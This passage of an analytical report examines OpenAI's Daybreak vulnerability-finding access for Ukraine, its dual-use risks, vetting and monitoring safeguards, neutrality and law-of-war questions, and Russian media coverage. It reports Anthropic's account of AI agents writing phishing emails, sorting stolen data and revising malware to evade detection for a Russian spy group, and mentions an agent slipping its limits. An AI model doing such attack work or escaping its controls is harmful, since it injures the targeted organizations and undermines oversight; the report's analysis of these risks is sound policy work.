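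| Tallinn Mechanism | Equipment, training, incident response | Civilian state bodies, operators | Donor governments | Civilian | About $210 million raised by end of 2024 |
| SpaceX | Satellite internet | State, army, companies | SpaceX, the US, Poland, other donors and users | Both | Active in 2026 |
| Palantir | Data analysis, Dataroom | Defense ministry, Brave1 | Not public | Mostly military | Active and growing in 2026 |
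| Google, with Kyivstar | Models for Diia.AI and the national language model | Digital ministry | Unclear | Civilian | Assistant launched in 2025; language model in development |
| OpenAI | Daybreak access, training | Digital ministry | OpenAI, according to the BBC | Civilian | Announced in September 2026 |

### What is new about Daybreak

Ukraine has received free security help from an American company before, and it has also used AI before. Jamie MacColl, a cyber researcher at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, told the BBC that Ukraine already had AI tools from other companies, including Google. UNITED24 Media, which relayed his remark, does not report which tools he meant. They could be security products or the models behind Diia. MacColl also expected Daybreak to be useful, given the scale of Russia's cyber operations.

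The digital ministry has also played a similar role since the first week of the invasion, finding foreign technology for other Ukrainian bodies. Companies often announced their help before the details were public, and many described it as civilian, as OpenAI does.

OpenAI's agreement with Ukraine appears to be new in its combination of supplier, customer and product. It gives a country at war vetted access to a frontier developer's models for security tasks that the public can't use them for. Palantir's software supports the fighting more directly, but the company built its business on selling to armies and intelligence agencies. Google's Gemini is a frontier model, but Diia uses it to help people get certificates. Another company may have secretly given Ukraine similar access, but OpenAI's is the first such agreement to become widely known.

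Daybreak also takes more work to use than Microsoft's help did in 2022. Microsoft's engineers wrote signatures that let security software block the FoxBlade malware with little work by the user. With Daybreak, Ukrainian specialists have to run the model, check its findings and repair the software.

With Daybreak, code and logs normally go to OpenAI's systems, so Ukraine has less control over its data than it does on the Avengers platform, where foreign companies can use the data but can't take it away. This hardly matters for a village council's website, but for a power station's control software, the ministry would have good reason to ask OpenAI for an arrangement more like the one the ministry gives British arms makers.

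OpenAI vets Ukrainian teams before they may use its less restricted models, just as Ukraine vets companies before they may enter the Dataroom. OpenAI can therefore reject a team that the Ukrainian government trusts with its secrets.

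## Whether a tool that finds software flaws can be purely defensive

A list of unrepaired flaws helps an attacker as much as a defender, which is why OpenAI vets the teams that get its less restricted models. The company still presents the Ukrainian project as civilian defense. The accuracy of that description depends on whether "defensive" refers to what the tool can do, what its users intend, or what OpenAI's rules permit.

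### Three meanings of "defensive"

A tool is defensive in capability if it is of little use for attack. Daybreak does not meet this standard. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application page for organizations, offers the company's models for "dual-use cybersecurity work", meaning work that can serve defense or attack. SecurityLab.ru describes tests in which OpenAI's specialized cyber model hacked a browser, found previously unknown flaws and worked its way up to full control of the system. Even writing patches is not purely defensive, because someone who compares the repaired program with the old one can often work out where the flaw was. Sorting a hospital's logs comes closest to being purely defensive, since few people need those logs except the hospital's defenders and an intruder already inside.

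A project is defensive in intention if the people involved want only to protect something. OpenAI says the purpose is to defend civilian infrastructure, and there is no sign that the ministry wanted anything else. But intentions can change, and the ministry can't vouch for every official who later reads a team's findings.

A project is defensive under the rules if the supplier forbids attacks. OpenAI's *Mohon Trusted Access for Cyber*, the Malay version of the application page, includes the standard legal terms in English, which allow only "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes". Government customers accept further terms that rule out offensive operations, unauthorized access, sabotage, data theft and "malware deployment or improvement". Their work must support an approved government mission, government systems or infrastructure that a government has validated as protected.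 These terms would probably let CERT-UA examine a hospital's server. Ukraine may have negotiated different terms, but OpenAI is very unlikely to have dropped the ban on attacks.

The agreement is therefore defensive in intention and almost certainly under the rules, but the tool can also be used for attacks. OpenAI can't argue that the tool is harmless, so it has to justify the agreement by arguing that the right people are getting the tool at the right time.

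### The defender's window

In an open letter on 27 August 2026, published by OpenAI as *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread "in the coming months". Until then, they argued, defenders can use AI to repair weaknesses that have built up over years. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) summarized the warning as meaning that organizations have only months to prepare. This period is the "defender's window" behind OpenAI's hurry to supply Ukraine.

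As a case for supplying Ukraine, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Attackers will soon have AI that is about as good at hacking as the best models are now.
2. Defenders who get such AI earlier can repair flaws before attackers use them.
3. Suppliers can tell defenders from attackers well enough.
4. Suppliers should therefore give defenders access now.

The letter is mostly about timing, while OpenAI's vetting is based on the belief that it can identify defenders. Many of the companies that signed sell AI or security services and would gain from a rush to buy them, so the number of signatures is not strong evidence that the warning is right.

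### Attackers already use AI

The best evidence of a threat to Ukraine came less than two weeks before the agreement, on 10 September, when Anthropic reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that a Russian spying operation had used its Claude models. Anthropic considers its evidence consistent with public reports that link the hackers to a group called Midnight Blizzard. Western intelligence agencies have attributed that group to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service (Martin, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, 2026).

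Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organizations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They included ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and arms companies. The count includes organizations that appeared only in the hackers' plans, so not all of them were victims. Anthropic also reports that the hackers scanned systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organizations, so the count probably leaves out some that they only scanned.

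The hackers copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. They also stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart. In another part of the operation, they took mail records from at least eight organizations. They also broke into messaging accounts, and their targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials.

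AI agents did much of the routine work, including preparing deceptive emails and organizing hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. They also revised the group's malware when security software began to detect it. The people running the operation mainly adjusted the agents' instructions.

Russian hackers therefore already benefit from commercial AI, but it is less clear that they can match Daybreak at finding flaws. The group got in mainly by deceiving people, and Anthropic found no sign that it had used the company's strongest models. Anthropic thinks the greater danger is AI letting attackers do every part of an operation faster and against more targets, not AI writing new exploits. If so, Ukraine needs help detecting intruders at least as much as it needs help repairing software.

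The evidence suggests that attackers will catch up soon. In November 2025, Anthropic described how a suspected state-sponsored group had let AI run attacks largely by itself. By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same way of working in every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in April, which implies that an ordinary frontier model would reach that level around November. Russian hackers would still have to get past a supplier's checks or wait for an equally good open-weight model. The premise is probably true, but nobody can say exactly when the window will close.

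### Whether a head start is enough

A head start helps only those who repair what they find, and Ukrainian institutions already have a large backlog of repairs.

A head start also helps defenders more if attackers would have found the same flaws. Suppose a state register has 100 serious flaws, and its owners repair 10 before Russian hackers search it. Without the repairs, the hackers would have found 20. If the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, the repairs will remove only 2 of those 20 on average, leaving 18 for the hackers to find. If both sides use similar models and find the same easy flaws first, the repairs could remove as many as 10.

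CERT Polska's work on MikroTik equipment suggests that defenders and attackers can find many of the same flaws, since attackers were already using two of the six it found before MikroTik's customers could get patches. But six flaws is a tiny sample, and the attackers may have learned of those two from someone else.

This premise therefore holds best for organizations that can repair software quickly. The developers of Diia may well be able to do so, but a regional hospital with two IT workers cannot. That is a reason to give the hospital help with repairs as well as access to the tool. It is a weak reason to withhold access, because finding a flaw harms the hospital only if the finding leaks.

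### Who counts as a defender

OpenAI often can't tell from a request whether the user is an attacker. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a "meaningful share" of threat activity in a gray zone, where the same request, such as translating a text or modifying code, could be innocent or abusive. In one case OpenAI investigated, users sought help with malware and what looked like phishing messages in Korean, but many of their requests could equally have come from ordinary software developers.

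Daybreak adds information about who the user is. If the user is a Polish bank, that information is nearly enough to show that the use is defensive, because a bank has little reason to break into anyone else's network. It is less conclusive for a state in an armed conflict, which has plenty of reason to do so.

Ukraine attacks Russian networks as well as defending its own. The ministry, now OpenAI's partner, helped start the volunteer IT Army through Fedorov's appeal in 2022. The volunteers were disorganized at first, but McLaughlin reports in *Russia-Ukraine cyber escalation* that many had become more skilled by late 2023. One group was collecting information about Russian spies and passing it to Ukrainian officials. Another had broken into Alfa-Bank, a bank favored by the Russian elite, and a source told McLaughlin that the SBU had helped. Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, has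 claimed its own operations, including an attack on Russia's tax service in December 2023.

The SBU also defends Ukrainian networks and is an obvious candidate for Daybreak Red. OpenAI can check that an applicant works for the SBU, but it can't tell from this whether a colleague will later use the applicant's findings against a Russian bank. That would be tempting because a flaw in widely used software exists on Russian computers too.

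Ukraine can still be a suitable partner. It is defending itself against an invasion, and many people would consider its attacks on Russian military networks justified. But OpenAI has promised a defensive project for civilian infrastructure, and it can't ensure the project stays within those limits simply by choosing a customer under attack.

The problem is much smaller for Blue than for Red. In OpenAI's tests, Blue access barely raised the share of advanced requests that GPT-5.6 Sol completed, so a Ukrainian hacking unit would gain little from Blue over an ordinary account. The specialized model available under Red completed nearly all of those requests. The defender's window is therefore a fairly strong argument for giving Ukrainian teams Blue, but the case for giving them Red depends much more on what OpenAI can find out about how they use it.

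### Three cases

OpenAI's rules cover how a team uses the model, but they are less clear about what the government may later do with what the team learns. How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the team is examining.

| What the team examines | Disclosure | Secrecy | Offensive use | What OpenAI could detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in Ukraine's own code | To the owner at once, to the public after the repair | Sensible until the repair | Almost none against Russia | The flaw, but not whether anyone repaired it |
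| A flaw in a product both sides use | To the maker, whose patch also protects Russian users | Possible, but leaves Ukrainian users exposed | Possible | The search and any exploit built with the model, but not who receives them |
| Captured Russian malware | To other defenders | Useful while watching an intruder | Possible, by adapting the malware | Requests to improve the malware, but not work done elsewhere |

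Russia does not run the software behind Ukraine's land register, so Ukrainian hackers could not use a flaw in it to attack Russia unless the flaw is in a common component that Russian software also contains. The more likely abuse is within Ukraine, where an official could use an unrepaired flaw to read citizens' records without permission.

OpenAI might also find it hard to confirm that the code is Ukrainian. A team that had stolen a Russian company's program could upload it as its own. Comments in Russian would prove little, because older Ukrainian programs may well contain them too.

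Suppose the team finds a flaw in a mail server program that ministries in Kyiv and Moscow both use. Daybreak's rules probably allow the search if the team runs its own copy of the program. CERT Polska examined MikroTik's software in much the same way.

If the team tells the software's maker about a flaw, the patch will protect both Ukrainian hospitals and Russian ministries. If it tells an intelligence service instead, that service might read Russian officials' mail for months, but every Ukrainian organization with the same program would remain open to anyone else who found the flaw. The team could quietly protect a few important Ukrainian servers by switching off the vulnerable feature, but it could hardly do this across the country without attracting attention.

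OpenAI's standard terms permit but do not require responsible disclosure, the practice of telling a software maker about a flaw so that it can prepare a patch. The terms' ban on offensive operations arguably covers passing the flaw to a hacking unit, but an analyst could tell a colleague about it in conversation and OpenAI would not know.

OpenAI might find out later if someone published an analysis of an attack in Russia and OpenAI still had records of the team's work. It might also notice that months had passed without a patch, though software makers are often slow for innocent reasons. A duty to report the flaw to the maker within 90 days, a common deadline among security researchers, would be easier to check, because OpenAI could ask for a copy of the report and the maker's reply.

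Even disclosing a flaw would not rule out its use in an attack. Once a patch is public, Ukrainian hackers could study it and attack unpatched Russian machines, as Russian groups did to Ukrainians with the WinRAR flaw.

When CERT-UA finds Russian malware on a ministry's computer, it needs to know what the program does and which other machines have it. Blue covers this work. The team can then warn other defenders, but if the warning is public, the attackers also learn that someone has found their malware. AI agents can now revise malware soon after security software recognizes it, so such warnings may lose their value faster. The team may have a good reason to stay quiet for a few days while it looks for other infected machines.

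An intelligence service might instead want to adapt the malware and use it against its makers. OpenAI's terms for governments forbid this, and it is the breach the company has the best chance of catching. An analyst who asks how the malware avoids detection could be working on defense or attack. One who asks the model to make it harder to detect has probably broken the terms, although defenders sometimes alter a sample to check that their detection rules still work. A careful attacker could get the explanation from OpenAI's model and use another to rewrite the malware.

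### Whether the safeguards work

Supporters of trusted access can reply that safeguards can be worthwhile without stopping every abuse. Vetting keeps out many strangers, logging makes misuse riskier for those who attempt it, and restricting use to authorized systems gives OpenAI clear grounds for ending access. OpenAI writes that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" but meaningfully reduce the risk of harm together with its other safeguards.

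The evidence is best for monitoring. Anthropic banned 832 accounts between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its cyber rules, after its automated safeguards and investigators identified them. This shows that a supplier can catch some attackers, but not what share. Martin points out that Anthropic's September account of misuse also gave no broader figures on how much misuse it detects. Anthropic stopped the Russian operation and shared what it had learned with authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate, but the hackers had already stolen a great deal.

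None of the operations Anthropic described involved malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. That is a mildly encouraging sign that restricted access and strong safeguards work. But both models had been available for only a few months, Mythos to relatively few users, and Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects.

Vetting also doesn't prevent someone from stealing an approved customer's access. In another case that Anthropic described, criminals stole a company's key for connecting software to an AI model and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. If Russian hackers stole such a key from an approved Ukrainian team, they would get the team's access without passing any checks. OpenAI requires customers to report a suspected theft immediately. It also normally accepts connections to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved internet addresses, which should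 make a stolen key much less useful.

There is less evidence that limiting work to authorized systems reduces misuse. OpenAI makes the user responsible for staying within the approved scope, and it has no obvious way to know who owns every machine a Ukrainian team examines. An honest team can also lose control of an agent, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face breach, so a written limit needs a technical barrier to enforce it.

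OpenAI can punish a breach if it discovers one. Its standard terms let it suspend a customer at its sole discretion, and in its principles for national security partnerships it reserves the right to narrow, suspend or end a partnership over "sustained or systemic misalignment". The threat is credible against a single team but less so against the whole country, because cutting off Ukraine would also take the tools away from people defending hospitals.

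There seem to be no public figures on how many approved Daybreak users have broken the rules or been suspended by OpenAI for it, so outsiders can judge the safeguards only by their design and by what other suppliers report about less carefully vetted customers.

Ukraine's need for secrecy makes misuse harder to detect. OpenAI can investigate a suspected breach more easily if it keeps detailed records, but those records would describe flaws that Ukraine hasn't yet fixed, so the ministry has good reason to ask for zero data retention. OpenAI requires an extra arrangement for GPT-6 Cyber projects with zero data retention, which may partly solve this problem. For the other models, an auditor trusted by both sides could hold the records inside Ukraine and publish the number of sessions it checked and the breaches it found.

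## What it means for a company to help one side in a war

Even if every Ukrainian team follows OpenAI's rules, the company is still helping a party to an armed conflict. This raises three separate questions: whether the United States breaches its neutrality by allowing the help, whether the company and its staff lose the protection civilians have in war, and whether a company should take a side at all.

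A company's help to one side in a war can be lawful and still be open to enemy action or moral objection. Between 1914 and 1917, American factories sold shells to Britain and France while the United States was neutral. The sales did not breach American neutrality, but Germany was entitled to seize the shells if it caught them at sea, and many Americans thought the trade was wrong.

### Whether the United States breaches neutrality

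The main rules on private trade are in the fifth Hague Convention of 1907, which the United States and Russia both ratified. Traditional law bars a neutral government from supplying war material to either side, but the Convention does not require it to stop private companies from exporting arms or "anything which can be of use to an army or a fleet".

Under the Convention, a neutral state also need not prevent a belligerent from using telegraph cables, telephone lines or radio equipment, even when private companies own them. If the state restricts such trade or communications, it must treat both sides alike. This duty falls on the state, so a company may sell to only one side. In 1915 Austria-Hungary complained that American arms were in practice reaching only its enemies, and Washington replied that it had no duty to stop the sales.

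Another passage in the Convention is more relevant to Daybreak. Citizens of a neutral country can lose their neutral status by acting in favor of a belligerent, but it generally exempts people who sell the belligerent supplies, lend it money or help with "police or civil administration". Protecting a land register is arguably a modern form of civil administration.

Lawyers have to apply these rules to digital services by analogy. Daybreak is partly like an exported product and partly like a telegraph cable. But a factory's involvement ends once it ships a shell, while OpenAI's models do new work on computers outside Ukraine every time a Ukrainian team sends a request.

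The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by legal experts at the invitation of a NATO-accredited research center, addresses this difference. Under its rules, a neutral state may not knowingly let a belligerent carry out acts of war from computer systems on its territory. If a Ukrainian unit used a model in a Texas data center to break into a Russian military network, and Washington knew, Russia would have grounds for complaint. Using the same model to check a hospital's code would not be an act of war. The manual binds no state, and the experts disagreed on some points of neutrality, including whether malicious software may cross a neutral country's networks as freely as a telegram.

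The exemption for private trade would not apply if the US government paid for or organized the access. Even then, software for repairing hospital systems would hardly count as war material.

The neutrality question has little practical importance here, because the US government has already sent Ukraine weapons worth tens of billions of dollars. Under the strict 1907 rules, that was a breach. Supporters of "qualified neutrality" argue that states may favor the victim now that the UN Charter forbids aggressive war. *Supplying Arms to Ukraine is Not an Act of War* (2022), by the American law professors Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro, defends the weapons deliveries. Critics reply that Russia can veto any Security Council decision naming it the aggressor, which leaves each government to decide who the victim is. A breach of neutrality would not by itself make the United States a party to the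 war, and Daybreak adds very little to what the US government has already done.

### Whether OpenAI and its staff lose civilian protection

The law of war forbids attacks on civilians unless they take a direct part in hostilities, and then only for as long as they do so. In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published guidance on what counts as direct participation. An act has to meet all three parts of its test:

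1. **Threshold of harm.** The act must be likely to harm a side's military operations or capacity, or to cause death, injury or destruction among people and objects protected from attack.
2. **Direct causation.** The harm must follow from the act in one causal step, or from a coordinated military operation of which the act is an integral part.
3. **A link to one side.** The act must be specifically designed to cause that harm in support of one side and to the detriment of the other.

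Under a separate test for buildings and equipment, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage at the time. Even then, the attacker must call off an attack that would do excessive harm to civilians compared with the expected advantage. Repairing a telephone exchange that is a military objective does not make a technician a target, but an attack on the exchange may lawfully kill him if the expected civilian harm is not excessive.

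A hospital is the easiest case. It has special protection, even when it treats wounded soldiers. It can lose that protection only if someone uses it for acts harmful to the enemy outside its medical work, such as storing ammunition for a nearby unit, and normally only after a warning has been ignored. Finding a security flaw in its patient records system does not harm Russian military operations, so the work fails the first part of the ICRC's test. Some of the patients may return to the front, but the law is designed to disregard this.

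A power grid that also feeds military bases is harder to classify. A substation supplying an air base may be a military objective, but that does not make the whole grid one. In March 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for two Russian commanders over strikes on Ukraine's power system. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes were aimed at civilian objects, and that the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive even for installations that might have been military objectives.

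An engineer who uses Daybreak to repair the grid's software is probably not taking a direct part in hostilities. The repair keeps the power on for a whole region, and any harm to Russian forces would come only after other people took several further steps. The ICRC treats ordinary work on infrastructure as part of the general war effort, and civilians who do such work keep their protection. That could change if the engineer were restoring power to a particular radar during an air raid, at the air force's request.

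The third case is a telecom network that the army uses to send orders. Its switches may well be military objectives even though millions of civilians also use them. According to the *Tallinn Manual*, any military use can make such an object a lawful target, provided it meets the rest of the definition of a military objective.

Reviewing the phone company's code months in advance is still ordinary maintenance. But if Russian intelligence is reading the army's orders through a flaw in that code and a specialist fixes it during a battle, the repair ends an enemy operation in one step, much as clearing a minefield does. The ICRC counts mine clearance as sufficient harm. The specialist could argue that the patch wasn't specifically designed to hurt one side, because it shuts out criminals as well as Russians. That argument is fairly good for a routine update but poor for one the army requested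 that morning.

Legal experts disagree about how broad the test should be. The *Tallinn Manual* records the view of some of its experts that strengthening one side's forces necessarily weakens the other, so even maintaining passive defenses on military systems could meet the threshold of harm. The Pentagon's law of war manual also sets a broader standard than the ICRC's, covering some acts that substantially help an enemy conduct or sustain combat. If Russia adopted the Pentagon's view, it could claim the right to target more of the Americans who help Ukraine.

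OpenAI's own staff are generally further from the fighting than the Ukrainian users. Someone who approves an account or teaches a class in ranking vulnerabilities is not participating directly, but an employee who helped CERT-UA remove intruders from a military network during an operation might be. According to the *Tallinn Manual*, finding a flaw or building an exploit for a particular attack on Russia would very likely count as direct participation.

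OpenAI's data centers could in theory become military objectives if they did important work for Ukraine's army. But Russia could not lawfully bomb one in the United States on that basis alone, since that would also be an attack on a country that is not fighting Russia. The physical danger is much greater for anyone OpenAI sends to Ukraine.

The ICRC has warned technology companies about these risks. In *One Click from Conflict* (2024), Jonathan Horowitz, an ICRC legal adviser, examined how digital services can expose a company's staff and property to attack. In October 2023, an advisory board convened by the ICRC urged technology companies to keep military data and communications separate from civilian ones as far as feasible. OpenAI could follow this advice by using separate projects and accounts for hospital and army work. This would be difficult with CERT-UA, which handles military incidents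 as well as those at hospitals and councils.

### OpenAI's rules on military use

OpenAI used to prohibit military work altogether. It has changed its position in several steps.

| Date | OpenAI's rule or agreement |
|---|---|
| Until January 2024 | Usage policy bans "military and warfare" |
| January 2024 | The phrase disappears, but bans on developing weapons and harming people remain |
| December 2024 | Partnership with the American arms company Anduril on defense against drones |
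| June 2025 | Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million |
| February 2026 | Agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks |
| September 2026 | Daybreak for Ukraine's civilian infrastructure |

Cyber defense was among the first reasons OpenAI gave for the change. In January 2024 it cited its work with the Pentagon agency DARPA on tools to secure open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on. The work it now offers Ukraine is very similar.

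Later agreements went further. OpenAI described the 2025 contract as mainly about administration, health care for service members and cyber defense, but the Pentagon's notice also included "warfighting". OpenAI announced three limits with the classified agreement: no mass surveillance of Americans, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. These limits allow much other military work. OpenAI's general usage policy, revised in October 2025, still forbids developing or using weapons and requires the company's approval for national-security and intelligence work.

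The phrase "civilian infrastructure" therefore sets a narrower limit than OpenAI's general policy. Defense organizations elsewhere already use Daybreak, so the limit doesn't come from Daybreak itself. OpenAI chose the limit for Ukraine and could probably relax it without rewriting its policy on military use.

A prank call has given outsiders some idea of what might come next. Biddle (2026), in *OpenAI Fooled by Russian Pranksters*, reported that the Russian comedians Vovan and Lexus held a 17-minute video call with three OpenAI employees while posing as the senior Ukrainian official Rustem Umerov. The employees were Sasha Baker, who had announced the Daybreak agreement, Caroline Zier, who leads strategic initiatives, and Ben Crampton, who works on European security. OpenAI confirmed that the call was a prank. The comedians published the recording on 11 November and may have edited it, so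 it is weaker evidence than a full transcript from OpenAI would be.

When the comedians asked about offensive military AI, Crampton replied that OpenAI wanted "as deep a relationship as we possibly can" with Ukraine but might not get there immediately. The Intercept, which published Biddle's article, summarized this as a wish to expand offensive military AI. Crampton did not refuse, but the answer was vaguer than that summary.

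Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Leadership Gets Fooled by Pranksters Pretending to be Ukrainian Officials*, adds that Crampton described many of the company's leaders as opposed to offensive military use. He considered it his team's job to explain to them that the line between offense and defense can be blurred. He also mentioned a contact with Ukraine's defense ministry through a colleague in Washington who had worked with the team behind Delta, Ukraine's battlefield data system. The employees also referred to talks with the Pentagon about supplying Ukraine with AI tools. If those talks led to a government program, the American state would be the supplier and the exemption for private trade would no longer apply.

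Life.ru's *От защиты к испытаниям на взлом* (2026) gives the most specific account of Daybreak itself. In the comedians' version, Crampton said that Ukrainian specialists had already used Daybreak Blue to find vulnerabilities, check patches and recover from attacks, and that the next step could be Red, which would test Ukraine's own systems more aggressively. The employees were also willing to admit to Daybreak other Ukrainian state bodies that run networks or critical infrastructure. The account should be treated with caution because Russia's digital ministry helps fund Life.ru, but it fits OpenAI's published description of the two levels and the NATO report in November that Ukraine's digital ministry "uses" Daybreak.

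This suggests that the people managing the relationship see civilian defense as a starting point, and that some of their superiors are more reluctant. It does not show that OpenAI has agreed to support Ukrainian attacks.

### Whether a company should take a side

Two arguments support helping Ukraine, and they lead to different policies. The first is that Russia attacked it. In March 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 141 to 5 to deplore Russia's aggression, so OpenAI is not relying on its own opinion of who started the war. This argument could justify supplying weapons as well as software patches, but only to Ukraine.

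The other argument is that hospitals, power and telephones serve civilians. According to InternetUA, George Osborne of OpenAI made this argument, saying that protecting civilian infrastructure allows people to go on living, working and using basic services. A person with no opinion about the war could accept it. But it justifies only help for civilians, and it applies equally to a hospital in the Russian city of Belgorod and one in Kharkiv.

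Critics can fairly object that OpenAI's help is selective. It does not offer its products in Russia, and it is not known to have made a comparable offer to hospitals in Sudan's civil war. The usual reply is that it is acceptable to help some people even when one can't help everyone. OpenAI also has a practical reason to exclude Russian state bodies, since Russian intelligence would probably misuse the tools. OpenAI presents its $1 billion program as global, which partly answers the complaint about other wars. It would have a better answer if it published its criteria for choosing countries.

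Another objection is that OpenAI is conducting a private foreign policy. Its unelected executives decide which government gets some of the best hacking tools in the world, much as SpaceX has made decisions about Starlink near the front. OpenAI can reply that Ukraine's elected government accepted the offer, that the US government can restrict such exports, and that refusing to help would also affect the war.

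That reply depends on OpenAI and Washington wanting roughly the same thing. During the prank call, the comedians asked whether the conflict between Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky could affect support for Ukraine. Vesti's *Пранкеры Вован и Лексус выяснили, какую помощь OpenAI готовит Украине* (2026) reports that Baker called the situation regrettable but assured them that much of the US government, and of OpenAI's staff, strongly supported Ukraine. Vesti belongs to Russia's state broadcaster and had an interest in presenting the Americans as divided. Even so, if Trump turned against Ukraine and OpenAI kept helping, the company could no longer cite his government's consent.

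Retaliation against a company that helps one side in a war could hurt people who had no say in the company's decision. On the morning of the 2022 invasion, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on the American company Viasat's satellite network, which Ukraine's army used. The attack also cut remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. OpenAI has many more customers than Viasat did, and an attack on its systems could interrupt the work of hospitals and companies around the world.

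The reply is that Russia attacks Western companies anyway, and that a company that gives in to an implied threat invites more threats. This is persuasive, but it does not help the German turbine owners. A company that takes a side owes it to its other customers to keep their systems well separated from the ones it uses for the war. The ICRC's advisory board recommends roughly the same thing.

The hardest objection is that the same reasoning applies to other wars. If an American company may give Ukraine advanced tools because Ukraine is the victim, a Chinese company may do the same for a state that it considers the victim. Both sides usually claim to be defending themselves, and many conflicts have no lopsided UN vote to settle which side is right. Companies could end up supporting opposite sides of most wars, each believing it was helping the defender.

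OpenAI could reduce this danger by relying on the argument from civilian need. A rule that suppliers may protect hospitals and power stations but may not help anyone attack would do little harm if every company in the world adopted it, and much less than a rule that suppliers may help whichever side they believe is right. The case for the agreement as announced is therefore strong, but it would weaken if the defense ministry joined the program, because OpenAI would then have to rely much more on its judgment of who is right in the war.

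### How Russia described the agreement

Most of the first Russian reports were plain news. The state agency RIA Novosti even kept OpenAI's reference to civilian infrastructure. The trade site SecurityLab.ru reported that OpenAI forbids using the program to attack other people's infrastructure.

Some outlets changed how the agreement came across by leaving out or adding details. Zvezda, the Russian defense ministry's television channel, reported it neutrally but did not mention its civilian purpose, and tagged the story "Kiev regime". Lenta.ru mentioned hospitals, energy and telecommunications, but ended by recalling that Rodion Miroshnik, an ambassador-at-large at the Russian foreign ministry, had in August accused Ukraine's forces of using AI to strike buses. The accusation had nothing to do with Daybreak, but a reader could easily have connected the two.

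The pro-war site ANNA News was more direct, with the headline *OpenAI бесплатно вооружает Украину ИИ* (2026), or "OpenAI is arming Ukraine with AI for free". The article calls Daybreak a hacking tool, but the site's summary of it repeats OpenAI's account of civilian defense almost word for word.

Ukraine's supporters also used warlike language. DonPress' *Создатель ChatGPT включился в войну с рф на стороне Украины* (2026) announced that ChatGPT's creator had joined the war against Russia on Ukraine's side. The site writes the abbreviation for the Russian Federation in lower case, a common Ukrainian insult, so it presumably meant the headline as praise. OpenAI had not legally joined the war, but people on both sides evidently liked the idea that it had.

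Russian coverage became more hostile after the prank. On 18 November, Vesti reported that OpenAI planned to expand its "military cooperation" with Ukraine, although OpenAI had never publicly described the Daybreak agreement as military. The comedians, Vovan and Lexus, said that they spent several weeks arranging the call and that a Ukrainian official in San Francisco helped them. They deny working for the Russian government, though their targets have often suited its foreign policy. The prank embarrassed OpenAI and may have made its staff warier of genuine Ukrainian officials, but there is no evidence that the Russian state ordered it as a punishment.

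Unnamed hackers had earlier claimed that they caused a ChatGPT outage because Ukrainian forces were using the chatbot to track Russian troops. The claim came through the Russian outlet Mash, and RT relayed it in a story preserved by News Sniffer, a site that records changes to news articles. Nobody is known to have confirmed either the attack or the military use.

As of early December 2026, no Russian official is publicly known to have threatened OpenAI over Daybreak, and no one has publicly linked a cyberattack on the company to the agreement. In October 2022, Konstantin Vorontsov, a Russian foreign ministry official, made a more general threat when he told a UN committee that commercial satellites used to help Ukraine could become legitimate targets for retaliation.

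## What each side gains and how far Ukraine depends on its suppliers

Ukraine gets expensive tools, training and technical support, apparently for free. OpenAI presumably expects something in return for accepting some commercial and political risk by helping a country at war. Ukraine can offer experience of real attacks and a reputation as a demanding customer. But the more its teams build their work around the tools, the more losing them would disrupt that work.

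### What Ukraine gets

The tools matter most where skilled people are scarce. Rafe Pilling, who directs threat intelligence at the security company Sophos, told the BBC that any initiative strengthening Ukraine's capable but heavily burdened cyber defenses "could provide a valuable force multiplier", according to UNITED24 Media. In other words, the same number of people could achieve more. If ten analysts spend 40% of their time sorting warnings and a model halves that, the team gains as much time as two extra analysts would provide, without having to recruit specialists willing to work for a state salary. But Pilling was talking about help in general, and the BBC published his comment on the day of the announcement, before there were any results.

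The training may outlast everything else, because an analyst who has learned to tell a model's real findings from its false alarms can do the same with another company's model. OpenAI has not put a value on its offer to Ukraine, so outsiders can't compare it with Microsoft's and Amazon's 2022 donations.

### What OpenAI may get

Jamie MacColl, a cyber researcher at the Royal United Services Institute, told the BBC that Western technology companies help Ukraine partly out of altruism and partly because an active war gives them valuable data and intelligence. Dmytro Kushneruk, the Ukrainian consul general who announced the agreement, also called the cooperation two-way. SecurityLab.ru writes that OpenAI regards Ukraine as a place to test defensive AI on real systems under constant pressure, but it quotes nobody from the company on this, so it may be the journalist's own interpretation.

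OpenAI can build a copy of a hospital network and have its own staff attack it, but a real Russian team may wait for months, return through an old vulnerability and change its malware as soon as someone detects it. If a model analyzes the logs of a real break-in and misses the intruder, OpenAI's engineers learn about a weakness they might never have found in an exercise.

Other foreign companies want this knowledge too. They and foreign officials filled an international forum on cyber resilience in Kyiv in February 2026, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Is Teaching Cybersecurity to the World*. Yegor Aushev, who helps run the forum, is looking for a "win-win approach" that gives the companies a reason to do business in Ukraine.

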